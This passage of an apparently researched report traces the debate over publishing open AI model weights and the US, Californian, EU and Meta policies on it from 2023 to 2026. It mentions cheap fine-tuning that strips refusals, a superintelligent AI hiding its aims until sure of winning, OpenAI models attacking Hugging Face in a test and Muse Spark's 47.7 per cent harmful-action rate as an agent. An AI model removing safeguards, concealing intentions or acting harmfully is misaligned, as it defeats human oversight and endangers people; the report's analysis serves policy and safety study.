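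*AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, a 2026 follow-up by the same author, put the lag at 6 to 12 months. It argued that most of the defences Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had recently proposed would fail against open models, because they relied on bad actors not having the weights.

Other researchers have tried to build defences into the weights. In a talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Stephen Casper said that choosing the training data carefully could make a model about ten times as resistant to tampering. But current methods withstood a couple of hundred steps of hostile training at best. A step is one small update to the weights, and ordinary training runs often include thousands. These methods make safeguards harder to remove, which may discourage casual users, but they won't stop a determined group.

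### Treating openness as a safety measure

Some researchers thought the other three approaches started from the wrong assumption. In a 2021 post, well before LLaMA, EleutherAI co-founder Connor Leahy argued that releasing a large language model would be good for safety, because researchers outside the big companies needed access to such models to study how the models worked and how they might go wrong.

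EleutherAI gave researchers more to study than Meta did. In 2023 it released Pythia, a family of models, along with their training data and copies saved at many points during training. Researchers could see when a model learned something and trace it to the text it learned from. Meta published only the finished weights of Llama 2, so researchers could study the model's behavior but not how that behavior developed during training.

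Nora Belrose of EleutherAI and Quintin Pope pointed out in *AI Is Easy to Control* (November 2023) that a developer can inspect every number in a neural network and adjust each one to make good behaviour more likely. Nobody can do this to a human brain, they argued, yet parents and schools mostly succeed in raising decent people. They put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at roughly 1 per cent.

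If they are right, there is less reason to keep models closed. But their argument is not in itself a reason to publish weights, because OpenAI can inspect and adjust its own weights without publishing them. It also does not address misuse, because a model that reliably does what its user wants will do so for a terrorist too.

A joint statement organised by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, made the broader political case for open models in October 2023, just before an international AI safety summit in Britain. The signatories, who included LeCun and the computer scientist Andrew Ng, accepted that people could abuse open models, but said the same was true of closed ones and that public access and scrutiny made technology safer. They also warned that hasty regulation could concentrate power in a few companies.

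Seger and colleagues had already raised the best objection, that selected researchers could do much of this work with special access to a closed model. But researchers mostly couldn't get such access. Companies decided who qualified and could withdraw permission, while anyone with a suitable computer could experiment on Llama 2 without asking.

It is less clear how much safety research needs the largest open models. In 2025 one commenter on LessWrong looked for work using the weights of DeepSeek's biggest models and found hardly any. Researchers mostly used models with 8 or 32 billion weights, which are cheaper to run. Others replied that people did use Llama 70B and would move to larger models as the tools improved. If the commenter was right, developers could still provide most of the benefit to safety research by publishing small models trained on data with the biology filtered out.

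### Did Meta's releases change anyone's mind?

The best evidence would be two conflicting texts by the same person, one from before Llama 2 and one from after, with the later one giving Meta's releases as the reason for the change. There don't seem to be any clear examples among the people discussed here.

Alexander nearly reversed his position, but for a different reason. In his 2015 essay *Should AI Be Open?*, he worried that OpenAI's plan to share its work would give dangerous AI to careless people. By 2026 he was neutral about open weights, partly because he no longer thought a leak would let anyone compete with the leading laboratories.

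Leahy moved in the opposite direction. A year after making the case for EleutherAI's releases, he was running Conjecture, a company with a formal policy of keeping potentially dangerous research secret, and in 2023 he signed the letter calling for a pause. But he had become more cautious before Meta trained Llama 2, so its release can't explain the change.

In 2023, Anderljung and his colleagues wrote mainly about standards and licences for developers. By May 2024, in a paper with Bernardi, his emphasis had shifted to how society could cope after an AI ability had spread. They gave the growing number of developers as one reason for this focus, and Meta's releases helped other developers catch up. But they added to the earlier proposals instead of withdrawing them, and Seger's 2023 paper, which Anderljung co-wrote, had already mentioned society's growing resilience.

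Seger also co-wrote a paper that was friendlier to open models. *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer et al., 2024) reported on a meeting in Italy of people from AI companies, universities and campaign groups. Seger, Toner and Aviya Skowron of EleutherAI were among its 18 authors, who agreed that open models were a "positive and enduring feature" of AI, though some future models might need restrictions. They also agreed that there was no compelling evidence that any major AI company had published a model it clearly shouldn't have, but stressed that methods for judging this were still poor.

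The 2024 paper by Bateman and colleagues is compatible with Seger's earlier warnings, though it sounds like a retreat from them. In 2023, Seger and her colleagues said that openness had done more good than harm so far and that the danger lay in future models. A year later, after Llama 2 and Llama 3, Bateman and colleagues said much the same but reversed the emphasis. Their paper came out on 23 July 2024, the day Meta released Llama 3.1, but they had met in April, so it couldn't have been a response to the 405B model.

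Karnofsky's two texts differ more in subject than in opinion. In 2022 he wrote about far more powerful AI and wanted companies to guard their weights. In 2024 he still wanted this for models past a tripwire, but said much more about the benefits of publishing models below it. Mowshowitz had titled sections of his newsletter "Open Model Weights Are Unsafe and Nothing Can Fix This", then called the strongest open model yet safe enough. The heading referred to his view that safeguards could not be made to last, which he still held in July 2024.

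Elmore, Toner and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research, don't appear to have published views on open weights before Llama 2 that could be compared with their later ones. Over time, people with fairly stable opinions about dangerous future models seem to have had to say which existing models they would accept. Each Llama release that passed without a disaster made it easier for them to accept existing models.

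### Greenblatt's case for not fighting releases

In May 2025 Anthropic said it could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, could significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological or other weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic did not release the model's weights, but other companies would probably soon have similar models, and some of those companies published their weights. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, Greenblatt (2025) concluded, somewhat reluctantly, that safety advocates shouldn't campaign against such releases.

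He guessed that publishing models of this kind would kill about 100,000 people a year on average, mostly by slightly raising the chance of a pandemic like Covid-19. He put that added chance at somewhat more than 0.1 per cent a year, and the deaths from Covid at about 30 million. An added chance of exactly 0.1 per cent would give 30,000 deaths a year, so his total requires a chance about three times higher or some much worse pandemics. He acknowledged that the estimate was very uncertain because it depends on how many slightly competent bioterrorists there are.

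Greenblatt thought the benefits might still be greater, because he was much more worried about AI taking over. He put the chance of takeover at roughly 30 per cent, and put expected deaths from takeover and other causes at perhaps 20 per cent of humanity, or about 1.6 billion people. Open weights could reduce the risk of takeover by helping outside researchers work on safety and by showing the public what AI could do.

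On Greenblatt's figures, a year of releases would need to reduce those expected deaths by only one part in 16,000 to prevent as many deaths as it caused. If the expected deaths are scaled down to match Belrose and Pope's estimate of about 1 per cent, the required reduction is about one part in 530. Both fractions are small, so the conclusion depends largely on whether openness reduces the danger of takeover at all. Greenblatt conceded that openness could also increase that danger by helping outsiders build more capable AI. The finding that safety researchers barely used the largest open models also weakens his case.

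He did not want anyone to campaign for the releases either. He said they would mean "paying a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit, and that a company that released weights without approval from a legitimate and impartial body would be acting aggressively. He wanted people to press companies to keep their existing promises, be honest about the dangers, remove virology from the training data and support screening DNA orders.

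Greenblatt's reasoning was partly political. Open models are popular, and he thought safety advocates would lose goodwill they needed for other things if they opposed them. Some people wanted to fight early releases anyway, to set a precedent for more dangerous ones. Greenblatt was unconvinced because advocates would be starting a big fight over a demand they didn't fully believe in, for a fairly small gain.

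He expected to change his mind about the releases themselves once models could speed up AI research substantially, perhaps by half, or could copy themselves and survive without human help. He would also worry more about models that could help invent new biological weapons. But he guessed that large companies and governments would probably not want to publish such models.

### Neutrality in 2026

In July 2026 Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Meta and more than a hundred other companies signed an open letter supporting open-weight AI. According to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open-Weight Models*, the campaign began after American officials suggested they might restrict Chinese open models. Some supporters of open weights assumed that AI safety advocates were behind the opposition.

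Alexander thought this was a reasonable guess but mostly wrong. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* he reported that most AI safety organisations had stayed "quietly neutral", and he knew of none that had made opposing open weights central to its work. A few had proposed policies that would have made open models unviable, but they treated this as an unfortunate side effect. He admitted he might have missed some organisations.

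He himself stayed neutral because he thought that governments hate to prepare for a disaster but react strongly, even excessively, after one. He concluded that advocates should use their influence to push for early action only where waiting for the first serious incident would be too late. He considered a takeover by superintelligent AI such a case, because the AI would try to give no warning before it was sure of winning.

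Alexander thought hacking was different because if criminals used open models to do billions of dollars of damage, people would panic and governments would ban the models long before the internet collapsed. He applied the same reasoning to biological attacks, most of which have killed nobody. AI would probably make such attacks twice as deadly before it made them a thousand times as deadly, and the first few deaths would lead to a ban. He thought the strongest counterargument was that attacks are rare and AI improves quickly, so there might be no small attack before a huge one. He considered this less likely, partly because hacking would probably alarm people first.

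He also saw some merit in the case for open weights, since people who can own their AI don't have to depend on a few companies for something that may become essential to their lives. He expected a ban eventually, but thought supporters of open weights deserved a chance to prove him wrong.

A ban after the first attack would not delete existing copies, which people might later find ways to improve. An American ban would also not apply in China. Alexander's plan therefore works only if the last models published before the ban never become capable of something much worse than the attack that prompted the ban.

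Despite this neutrality, some people still objected. Malo Bourgon, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations, asked Canadian parliamentarians whether they would want a model that could help discover drugs to be open-source if it might also help someone create an unprecedentedly powerful biological weapon. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, he suggested such models should probably come under some kind of framework. This is close to what Anderljung and colleagues had wanted in 2023, but Bourgon raised openness as one question within a larger argument about dangerous AI.

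Mowshowitz covered the industry letter in *AI #179 Part 2* because he felt he had to, and told most readers they could skip those sections. Tech Policy Press called a ban on open models "a terrible idea", but argued that developers of open models, like those of closed ones, should have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level. Many people in the debate could probably have accepted that position.

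## What limits did governments place on open weights?

No government prevented Meta from releasing a Llama model. The senators who questioned Meta in June 2023 had no law they could use to stop the company. Over the next three years, the US government studied open weights and chose not to restrict them, and California's governor vetoed a safety bill that the legislature had passed. The European Union adopted a law that lets developers publish powerful models but requires them to test the models and manage the risks.

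### Biden's executive order

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which gave federal agencies instructions on AI, on 30 October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023). For any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, companies had to tell the government their training plans, who held the weights, how they protected the weights from theft, and the results of their tests for dangerous abilities. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. Companies could still publish the weights after reporting this information.

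Biden asked only for advice on open weights themselves, giving the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public and recommend a policy. He noted that publishing weights could bring "substantial benefits to innovation, but also substantial security risks". The work went to the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises presidents on telecommunications and the internet.

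The study covered "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as models with at least tens of billions of parameters that are very good at seriously dangerous tasks, or that someone could easily modify to be so. Helping non-experts make biological weapons was one example. A model could meet the definition even if its developer had added safeguards, which is sensible for open weights. The NTIA applied the term rather loosely, counting Llama 2 70B although nobody had shown that it was very good at any such task.

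### What people told the NTIA

In February 2024, the NTIA requested comments through *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) and received 332. It drew heavily on them for its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024).

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together AI companies and campaign groups, pointed out that a release can't be undone and that it is hard to monitor what people do with the model afterwards. Supporters argued that restrictions could keep specialised biological models away from would-be attackers and stop hostile states from building on American work.

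Opponents replied that restrictions would make advanced models less transparent, slow safety research and push talent and investment abroad. They also argued that the risks would remain if other countries kept publishing weights. Some commenters thought that the First Amendment protected the publication of weights, since some American courts had extended its protection to open-source software. Zuckerberg made several of the same arguments in his essay a week before the NTIA reported.

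The NTIA judged open models by their marginal risk, much as Kapoor and colleagues had proposed. It chose to monitor the risks and prepare to act, after also considering whether to restrict publication or to accept and perhaps promote openness.

### Why monitor and not restrict?

In a report published on 30 July 2024, the NTIA advised the US government not to restrict the weights of "currently available systems" (NTIA 2024). It concluded that the evidence was too weak to show either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be. It added that a ban would make better evidence harder to get, because researchers and officials would have fewer models to study.

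This last argument is true of research that needs the weights. But some of the evidence that openness produces would be evidence of harm, and by the time it appeared, the model would be on thousands of computers. The NTIA warned that proof of a serious risk might appear only after someone had built or released a model that posed it.

The NTIA proposed monitoring the best closed models, with independent experts or the government auditing some of them. The abilities of these models were a good guide to what open models would be able to do later. If a closed model turned out to be dangerous, the government could restrict open models before they caught up. The NTIA called this lag between closed and open models the "policymaking runway".

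The lag between closed and open models has to be long enough for a government to act. Biden allowed nine months for the study alone, more than twice the average lag of four months that Epoch measured in early 2026. The NTIA admitted that the government could not yet monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively. The NTIA's plan was reasonable for the models of July 2024, but it depended on officials becoming much faster.

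### What would have triggered restrictions

The NTIA thought the government should consider intervening once the marginal risks of a class of models "substantially outweigh" the marginal benefits. For each danger, officials would choose measurable warning signs, set a threshold for each, and decide in advance which responses to consider. Restricting weights would be only one possible response. Better spam filters or tighter control of dangerous materials might work as well at less cost.

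An appendix to the report applies this to a model that helps someone build a weapon. The responsible agency would ask how much training a person needed to succeed with the model's help, and how easily they could buy the materials. If someone with a specialised master's degree could succeed with the model's help, using materials that anyone could legally buy from a specialist supplier, the agency would consider restricting either the model or the materials.

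Restricting weights was always among the options if a hobbyist or an average adult could build the weapon, but never if building it required a doctorate.

The NTIA offered this example as an illustration and left the actual thresholds to specialists, but it shows roughly how serious the risk would have had to be to justify restrictions. The Llama models do not seem to have come close. Meta's uplift studies found no significant benefit, though Meta left out details that outsiders would need to judge the studies. The example omits how likely the person would be to succeed, which Karnofsky specified in the tripwire he proposed later that year. A model that gives a hobbyist a 1 per cent chance of success poses a much smaller risk than one that gives a 50 per cent chance.

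### The repeal

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he ordered officials to identify actions taken under it that conflicted with his own AI policy and to suspend, revise or rescind them (Federal Register, 2025). The revocation changed little about what Meta could publish, because the NTIA had recommended no restrictions, but it ended the requirement to report large training runs. The AI Safety Institute, which Biden's administration had set up, was renamed CAISI and continued to test open models.

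In its last days, Biden's administration had also issued a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. The rule exempted published weights and any closed model weaker than the best open one, because restricting a model achieves little when a better one is freely available. Each stronger open release would therefore have exempted more closed models. Trump's administration announced in May 2025 that it would scrap the rule.

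### California's SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener introduced a stricter proposal, SB 1047, in February 2024. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research and campaign group, co-sponsored it. The final bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million.

Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, protect the weights from theft and make sure it could shut the model down. Before release, it would have had to test whether the model could cause or substantially help with a "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the state's attorney general could have sued if it broke the rules.

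Two parts of the bill were especially hard on open-weight developers. Critics read an early version of the shutdown duty as covering every copy of a model, including those on other people's computers, which no open-weight developer could have complied with. The bill also made developers responsible for modified copies, so Meta might have had to answer for a version of Llama that a stranger had trained to help terrorists.

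Meta objected in a letter to Wiener in June 2024. It argued that the bill would make AI less safe, endanger the open models that small companies rely on, and require developers to meet standards that did not yet exist. It also complained that anyone who published a model would have to accept an unmanageable legal risk for what other people did with it.

Wiener and the sponsors changed the bill several times that summer. They limited the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled, which solved the first problem. They also made anyone who modified a model responsible for the result, but only if they used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million. Other amendments removed a proposed new regulator and criminal penalties, and made it harder for the attorney general to sue before harm occurred.

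The $10 million rule helped Meta much less than the change to the shutdown duty. Nearly every modification that worried safety researchers cost less than $10 million, so it would have remained the original developer's responsibility. Stanford researchers had turned LLaMA into Alpaca for under $600, and removing a model's refusals is also cheap.

Supporters could fairly reply that this was the duty's purpose. A developer knows before it publishes a model that people will remove the refusals, so it can test a version without them first. If that version is harmless, the duty requires little beyond the tests. If it could help kill thousands of people, the developer shouldn't publish it. Meta's objection about standards was stronger. Amodei had told the Senate a year earlier that the science of testing was at an early stage, so a company could not easily know which tests a court would later find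 adequate.

The legislature passed the bill at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. His main reason was the bill's scope rather than open weights. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them for something risky, while smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous. Any threshold based on size or cost has this weakness, but it is a poor reason to have no rule for the large models.

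A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which left out most of what had made SB 1047 difficult for open weights. Large developers have to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents, but they don't have to be able to shut a model down, and the state can't forbid a release because the model seems too dangerous.

### The EU's partial exemption

The EU's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, nine days after Meta released Llama 3.1. Its rules for general-purpose models began to apply a year later. Every developer of these models must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training data.

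The Act exempts open models from the first two of these duties. To qualify, a model's developer has to publish its weights and information about its design and use, under a licence that lets people use, change and share the model freely. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission explained that a licence does not qualify if it restricts use above a certain number of users. Meta's licence appears to fail this test because of its clause about 700 million monthly users. Whether Meta's models are "open source", which the Open Source Initiative had disputed, therefore has legal consequences in Europe.

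The exemption also excludes models that pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such a risk. Unless the developer persuades the Commission that its model is an exception, it has to test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, whether or not it publishes the weights.

Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross the threshold. According to the Act's preamble, early notice is especially important for open models because compliance may be harder to secure after release. The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but for open weights this has the same weakness as the recalls Russell proposed to the Senate in 2023.

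The Commission also published a voluntary code of practice to help companies comply. Meta refused to sign it in July 2025 but remained subject to the Act. Like the American export rule, the code exempts a model from its security requirements if anyone can download a more capable one. This is sensible for each company taken separately, but one developer's decision to publish a model can lower the protection required of its competitors.

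### Where Llama 3.1 405B fell

Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train Llama 3.1 405B, by the rule of thumb of six operations per weight per training token. This is almost four times the European threshold but less than 40% of the US federal and Californian ones.

| Rule | Threshold | Was Llama 3.1 405B above it? | Main consequence for a model above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10²⁶ | No | Developer reports training, security and test results |
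| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10²⁶, and over $100 million | No | Developer tests the model and may not release it if the risk is unreasonable |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Yes | Developer tests the model, reduces systemic risks and reports serious incidents |

To reach 10²⁶ operations, Meta would have had to train the 405B model on about 41 trillion tokens, more than two and a half times as many as it used. The model, the first open one that Meta described as frontier-level, was therefore outside both American schemes. The Act had no immediate effect on it in Europe either, because developers have until August 2027, three years after Meta released the weights, to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

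The NTIA doubted that any single number could identify dangerous models for long. It pointed out that Llama 3 8B outperformed Llama 2 70B on several tests, although it was far too small to count as a dual-use model. This is a strong objection to counting parameters but a weaker one to counting operations. Meta trained the smaller model on more text, so by the same rule of thumb it used about 7 × 10²³ operations, almost as many as the 8 × 10²³ it used for the larger one.

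The number of operations used to modify a model is a poor guide to the capabilities the modification adds. Muennighoff and colleagues used 16 chips for 26 minutes to teach an open model to reason. Even at their full advertised speed, those chips would have performed about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than a millionth of the number at which SB 1047 would have made the person modifying a model responsible for it.

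### From promoting open models to fearing Chinese ones

In July 2025 Trump's administration published its AI Action Plan, which came close to the third policy the NTIA had considered and rejected. It called open models valuable for start-ups, research and American influence abroad, and left developers to decide whether to publish their models. The government would help by giving researchers and small companies better access to computing power. The plan also called for tests of Chinese models, including tests of whether they repeated the Communist Party's views.

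By 2026 the administration had become more interested in seeing powerful models before the public did, and on 2 June Trump signed an order that asks companies to give the government up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before wider release. Tom's Hardware reported that an earlier draft had allowed 90 days. Officials would use a classified benchmark to decide which models the order covers. Companies do not need a licence or permission to release a model. The law firm WilmerHale noted in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) that much was unsettled, including how the government would handle model weights and who else might receive them.

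Early access for testers matters more for an open model than for a closed one, because they can prevent a bad release that couldn't be recalled later. But the scheme is voluntary for developers, and by then the strongest open models came from China.

Pressure to restrict open models grew in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open model that beat leading American ones on some tests. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, other tech giants caution against open-source AI ban in open letter* (2026) recounts a White House official's claim that Moonshot had distilled it from Anthropic's Fable 5. The article also mentions a report that some officials wanted to limit the use of open models, and that the Commerce Department had considered blocking access to Chinese ones the year before.

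The administration was divided. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, publicly supported open weights while other officials accused Chinese companies of copying American models. *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models* (Chow, 2026) described growing speculation about restrictions that would address national security risks and slow the spread of Chinese models.

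Those aims call for different rules. A ban on Chinese models might persuade American companies to buy from American suppliers, and it would protect them from any hidden flaws in the Chinese models. It would do much less to prevent misuse, because a criminal willing to break into a hospital's computers will not be deterred by a ban on the software. It also would not stop people in other countries from downloading the same weights.

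### The industry letter and its signatories

The industry's open letter supporting open weights came out on 24 July 2026 with 25 companies and organisations as its original signatories. The version in Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists them, including Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Hugging Face and Mozilla. They warned against "premature restrictions" that would weaken competition or drive innovation overseas, and asked for more public investment in computing power, datasets and testing.

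OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not on that first list. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* pointed out that these companies had the most to gain from a crackdown. OpenAI had signed by the next day, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta warning about dangers*, so the early reports that it had not signed were correct at the time. The list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which had passed 270 names by 3 August, includes OpenAI, Google and Amazon but not Anthropic.

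Signatories did not commit to releasing any weights. By then Meta had withheld the weights of its own leading model, and OpenAI and Google also kept their strongest models closed. The letter is good evidence that most of the industry opposed a ban, but it provides little evidence of which models the signatories considered safe to release. Some signatories also had an obvious commercial interest. Axios observed that Nvidia gains from every additional model that creates demand for its chips.

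The signatories conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since developers lose control of them and modified versions are hard to trace. They replied mainly that defenders need models as good as the attackers'. They added that closed models can also fail or be breached, and that relying on a few of them leaves society with a few points of failure. They asked for laws against unlawful copying through distillation, rather than a general restriction on training one model with another's outputs.

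An incident that same month lent some support to the argument about defenders. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test, Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's Fable 5, but the model's safeguards could not identify the company as a defender. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face told CNBC that the company then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, and quickly contained the attack. Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*, apparently a copy of CNBC's report, includes his account.

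Anthropic could have avoided the problem by giving trusted defenders a version with fewer safeguards, but a company under attack may not have time to apply for it. An attacker could have used GLM-5.2 just as freely, which illustrates Amodei's concern. He has argued that as open models improve, it becomes more dangerous that no one can revoke or update their weights.

As of early October 2026, the US government does not appear to have restricted Chinese or American open weights. American developers could still publish a model without government permission, as Meta had done with LLaMA's successors. The strongest legal duties on developers who did so came from European law.

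## Under what conditions did Meta say it would withhold a model?

American law left developers to decide which models were too dangerous to publish, so Meta set its own conditions. Its executives first described them loosely in interviews. In February 2025 Meta wrote a framework with named risk levels, and in April 2026 it rewrote the framework and launched its new leading model without publishing the weights. Meta does not appear to have said that any model failed its tests for open release, so outsiders have to judge from its conduct whether the conditions affected its decisions.

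### Conditions without thresholds

In October 2023, Joelle Pineau, who led Meta's fundamental AI research, said that Meta released models to smaller groups when it did not know what harm they might do. Meta had tried this with LLaMA in February, and one of the approved applicants apparently leaked it.

Zuckerberg told Dwarkesh Patel in an April 2024 interview that he hadn't committed to releasing everything. If there was "some qualitative change" in what a model could do and publishing it seemed irresponsible, he said, "then we won't". When Patel asked what kind of change he meant, Zuckerberg found it hard to answer in the abstract, because any product can behave badly and he thought that was acceptable as long as Meta could mitigate it. That standard suits Meta's own chatbot better than a published model, since people who download the weights can undo the mitigation.

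A month later, at a summit in Seoul, Meta and 15 other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to set its own thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable, and to publish them before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. If it could not keep the risks below those thresholds, it would, in the extreme, choose "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The signatories included the Emirati institute behind Falcon and the Chinese company now called Z.ai, but not DeepSeek or Alibaba.

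Zuckerberg wrote in his July 2024 essay that Meta tested its models before release, but he named no test result or other condition that would lead it to withhold one. Meta had not broken a promise, because it still had seven months to meet the Seoul deadline. But readers could reasonably have concluded, as Mowshowitz did, that Meta intended to keep publishing stronger models indefinitely.

### The framework of February 2025

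Meta published its Frontier AI Framework on 3 February 2025, a week before the Paris summit. The framework began with catastrophes Meta wanted to prevent, such as small groups with little skill making a known biological weapon, or an AI system breaking into a well-protected company network from start to finish (Meta, 2025). For each, Meta described threat scenarios, meaning the steps by which someone might use a model to cause the catastrophe. Meta would test whether a model had the abilities a scenario required, then give the model one of three ratings. The table compares the original rules with the version of April 2026.

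| Rating | Condition in 2025 | Meta's response in 2025 | Condition in 2026 | Meta's response in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate (2026: "moderate or lower") | No significant uplift towards a threat scenario | Release | Could not substantially contribute to a scenario | Deploy |
| High | Significant uplift, but not enough to enable a scenario | Do not release; reduce the risk to moderate | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario | Deploy only with safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
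| Critical | Would uniquely enable a scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Stop development | Further development could substantially contribute, or deployment would uniquely enable a scenario and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Continue only with sufficient safeguards |

The critical rating was very hard to reach in 2025 because it applied only if a scenario would not occur without that particular model. If Meta and a Chinese company each built a model that could guide a beginner through making a weapon, the beginner could use either one, so strictly speaking neither would be critical.

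Meta could still have rated its model high-risk and withheld it. But it defined an uplift study as one whose control group may use existing AI models as well as textbooks and the internet. Once the Chinese company had published its model, Meta's might have added little to what the control group could already do. Six months earlier, Zuckerberg had used a Google search as the comparison, so the baseline did not shift as other companies released models.

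Meta could also lower a critical rating. It would pause development and ask whether an attacker would still face other barriers to causing the catastrophe. If it found one, it would add a new scenario to the framework and run the tests again, and the model's rating could drop to high. This is sensible if Meta has overlooked a barrier, but a company that has spent billions on a model has a strong incentive to find one. Meta set no numerical limits for uplift, because it thought the science of testing wasn't good enough, and left the final judgement to senior staff.

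Even so, this was the first time Meta had described in writing a class of models it would not release. The company still seemed committed to openness, writing in its blog post on the framework that open-sourcing AI "is not optional; it is essential", according to TechRadar's *Meta reveals what kinds of AI even it would think too risky*.

### Llama 4 and the letter of July 2025

Meta released the weights of the first two Llama 4 models in April 2025. Its framework covered only models more advanced than any that already existed, and these two were not, so on a strict reading Meta did not have to rate them.

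The release went badly. Fortune (2026) recalled a year later that Meta had admitted raising its benchmark scores with specialised versions it never released, while the public version did worse. DeepSeek had already overtaken Meta in open models, which *Meta Superintelligence* (Patel, Ontiveros and Zhou, 2025) called "the real wake-up call". Zuckerberg rebuilt the company's AI organisation. Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of the data company Scale AI, largely to hire Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, and members of its safety and evaluation laboratory. *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026) reported that Meta also offered some researchers and engineers packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

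On 30 July 2025 Zuckerberg published *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter about giving everyone their own very capable AI. He wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". On an earnings call the same day, he said his thinking hadn't particularly changed, since Meta had never published everything. But he also said that some models were becoming too big for most people to use, and wondered whether sharing them would mainly help competitors. Meta did not have a closed flagship model to justify until eight months later.

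### The rewrite and the closed Muse Spark

Meta launched Muse Spark in its own apps on 8 April 2026 and did not publish the weights. The second version of its framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, is dated the day before.

Meta recorded in its change log that it had replaced "Stop" with "Develop with Mitigations" and "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations". The old rules also allowed Meta to continue once it had reduced the risk to moderate, so the change is smaller than it sounds. But the new wording makes going ahead the normal outcome. One passage lets Meta continue developing a critical model if catastrophic risks are within "acceptable levels". METR (2025) had noted that there was no consensus on how to determine such a level.

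Other changes made the framework stricter. A model now needed only to "substantially contribute" to a scenario to count as high, whether or not another company had something similar. Meta chose which catastrophes to include by comparing them with what people could do without general-purpose AI, which removed part of the shifting baseline, although its definition of an uplift study still included existing AI models. It also added the danger of people losing control of AI and extended the rules to any model it trained with at least 10²⁶ operations.

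The testing provisions matter most for open weights. Before a closed release, Meta assumes that attackers can only send the model crafted prompts. Before an open release, it also considers attackers who train the model further, and it does some of this training itself to estimate the most the model could do. Mowshowitz had asked for this kind of test in 2024. If Meta carries it out properly, a model with dangerous biological knowledge should fail, because refusals alone won't survive further training. This is the closest Meta has come to publishing a rule for withholding open weights, though it never stated it as one.

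Muse Spark was such a model. In its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, nearly three weeks after the launch, Meta rated the model's chemical and biological risk as high before safeguards. On some tests of biological knowledge and laboratory problem-solving, the model did substantially better than human experts. Meta lowered the rating to moderate after training the model to refuse dangerous requests, building systems to deter people who kept trying, and tracking users' behaviour over time. Of these safeguards, only the trained refusals could have been released with the weights. Meta did not test what malicious further training could do, because it assumed that users would not have the weights.

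The same report shows how much freedom a company has when it sets its own limits. Meta's framework gave 50 per cent as an example of the highest acceptable rate of harmful actions when a model is tested as an autonomous agent. Muse Spark's rate was 47.7 per cent, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero. Meta may well have known its model's score when it chose the limit. It argued that the result mattered little for the first release because Muse Spark lacked the abilities needed to escape control.

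### Two open models and a stronger closed one

On 10 August 2026 Zuckerberg published an essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, arguing that superintelligence should be distributed widely instead of centralised. Fortune (2026) took this as a jab at OpenAI and Anthropic. The same day Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model derived from Muse Spark, and promised to open Muse Spark 1.2 "in the next few weeks", according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). Glimmer has an Apache 2.0 licence, which the Open Source Initiative approves. The licence has no acceptable use policy and no clause about 700 million users, so Meta gave up even its written ban on weapons development.

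Muse Spark 1.2 was the most advanced model Meta offered at the time, but it no longer was when its weights came out just over nine weeks later.

| Date | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | Published |
| 8 April 2026 | Muse Spark | Withheld |
| 10 August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Published |
| 12 October 2026 | Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | Withheld |
| 15 October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Published |

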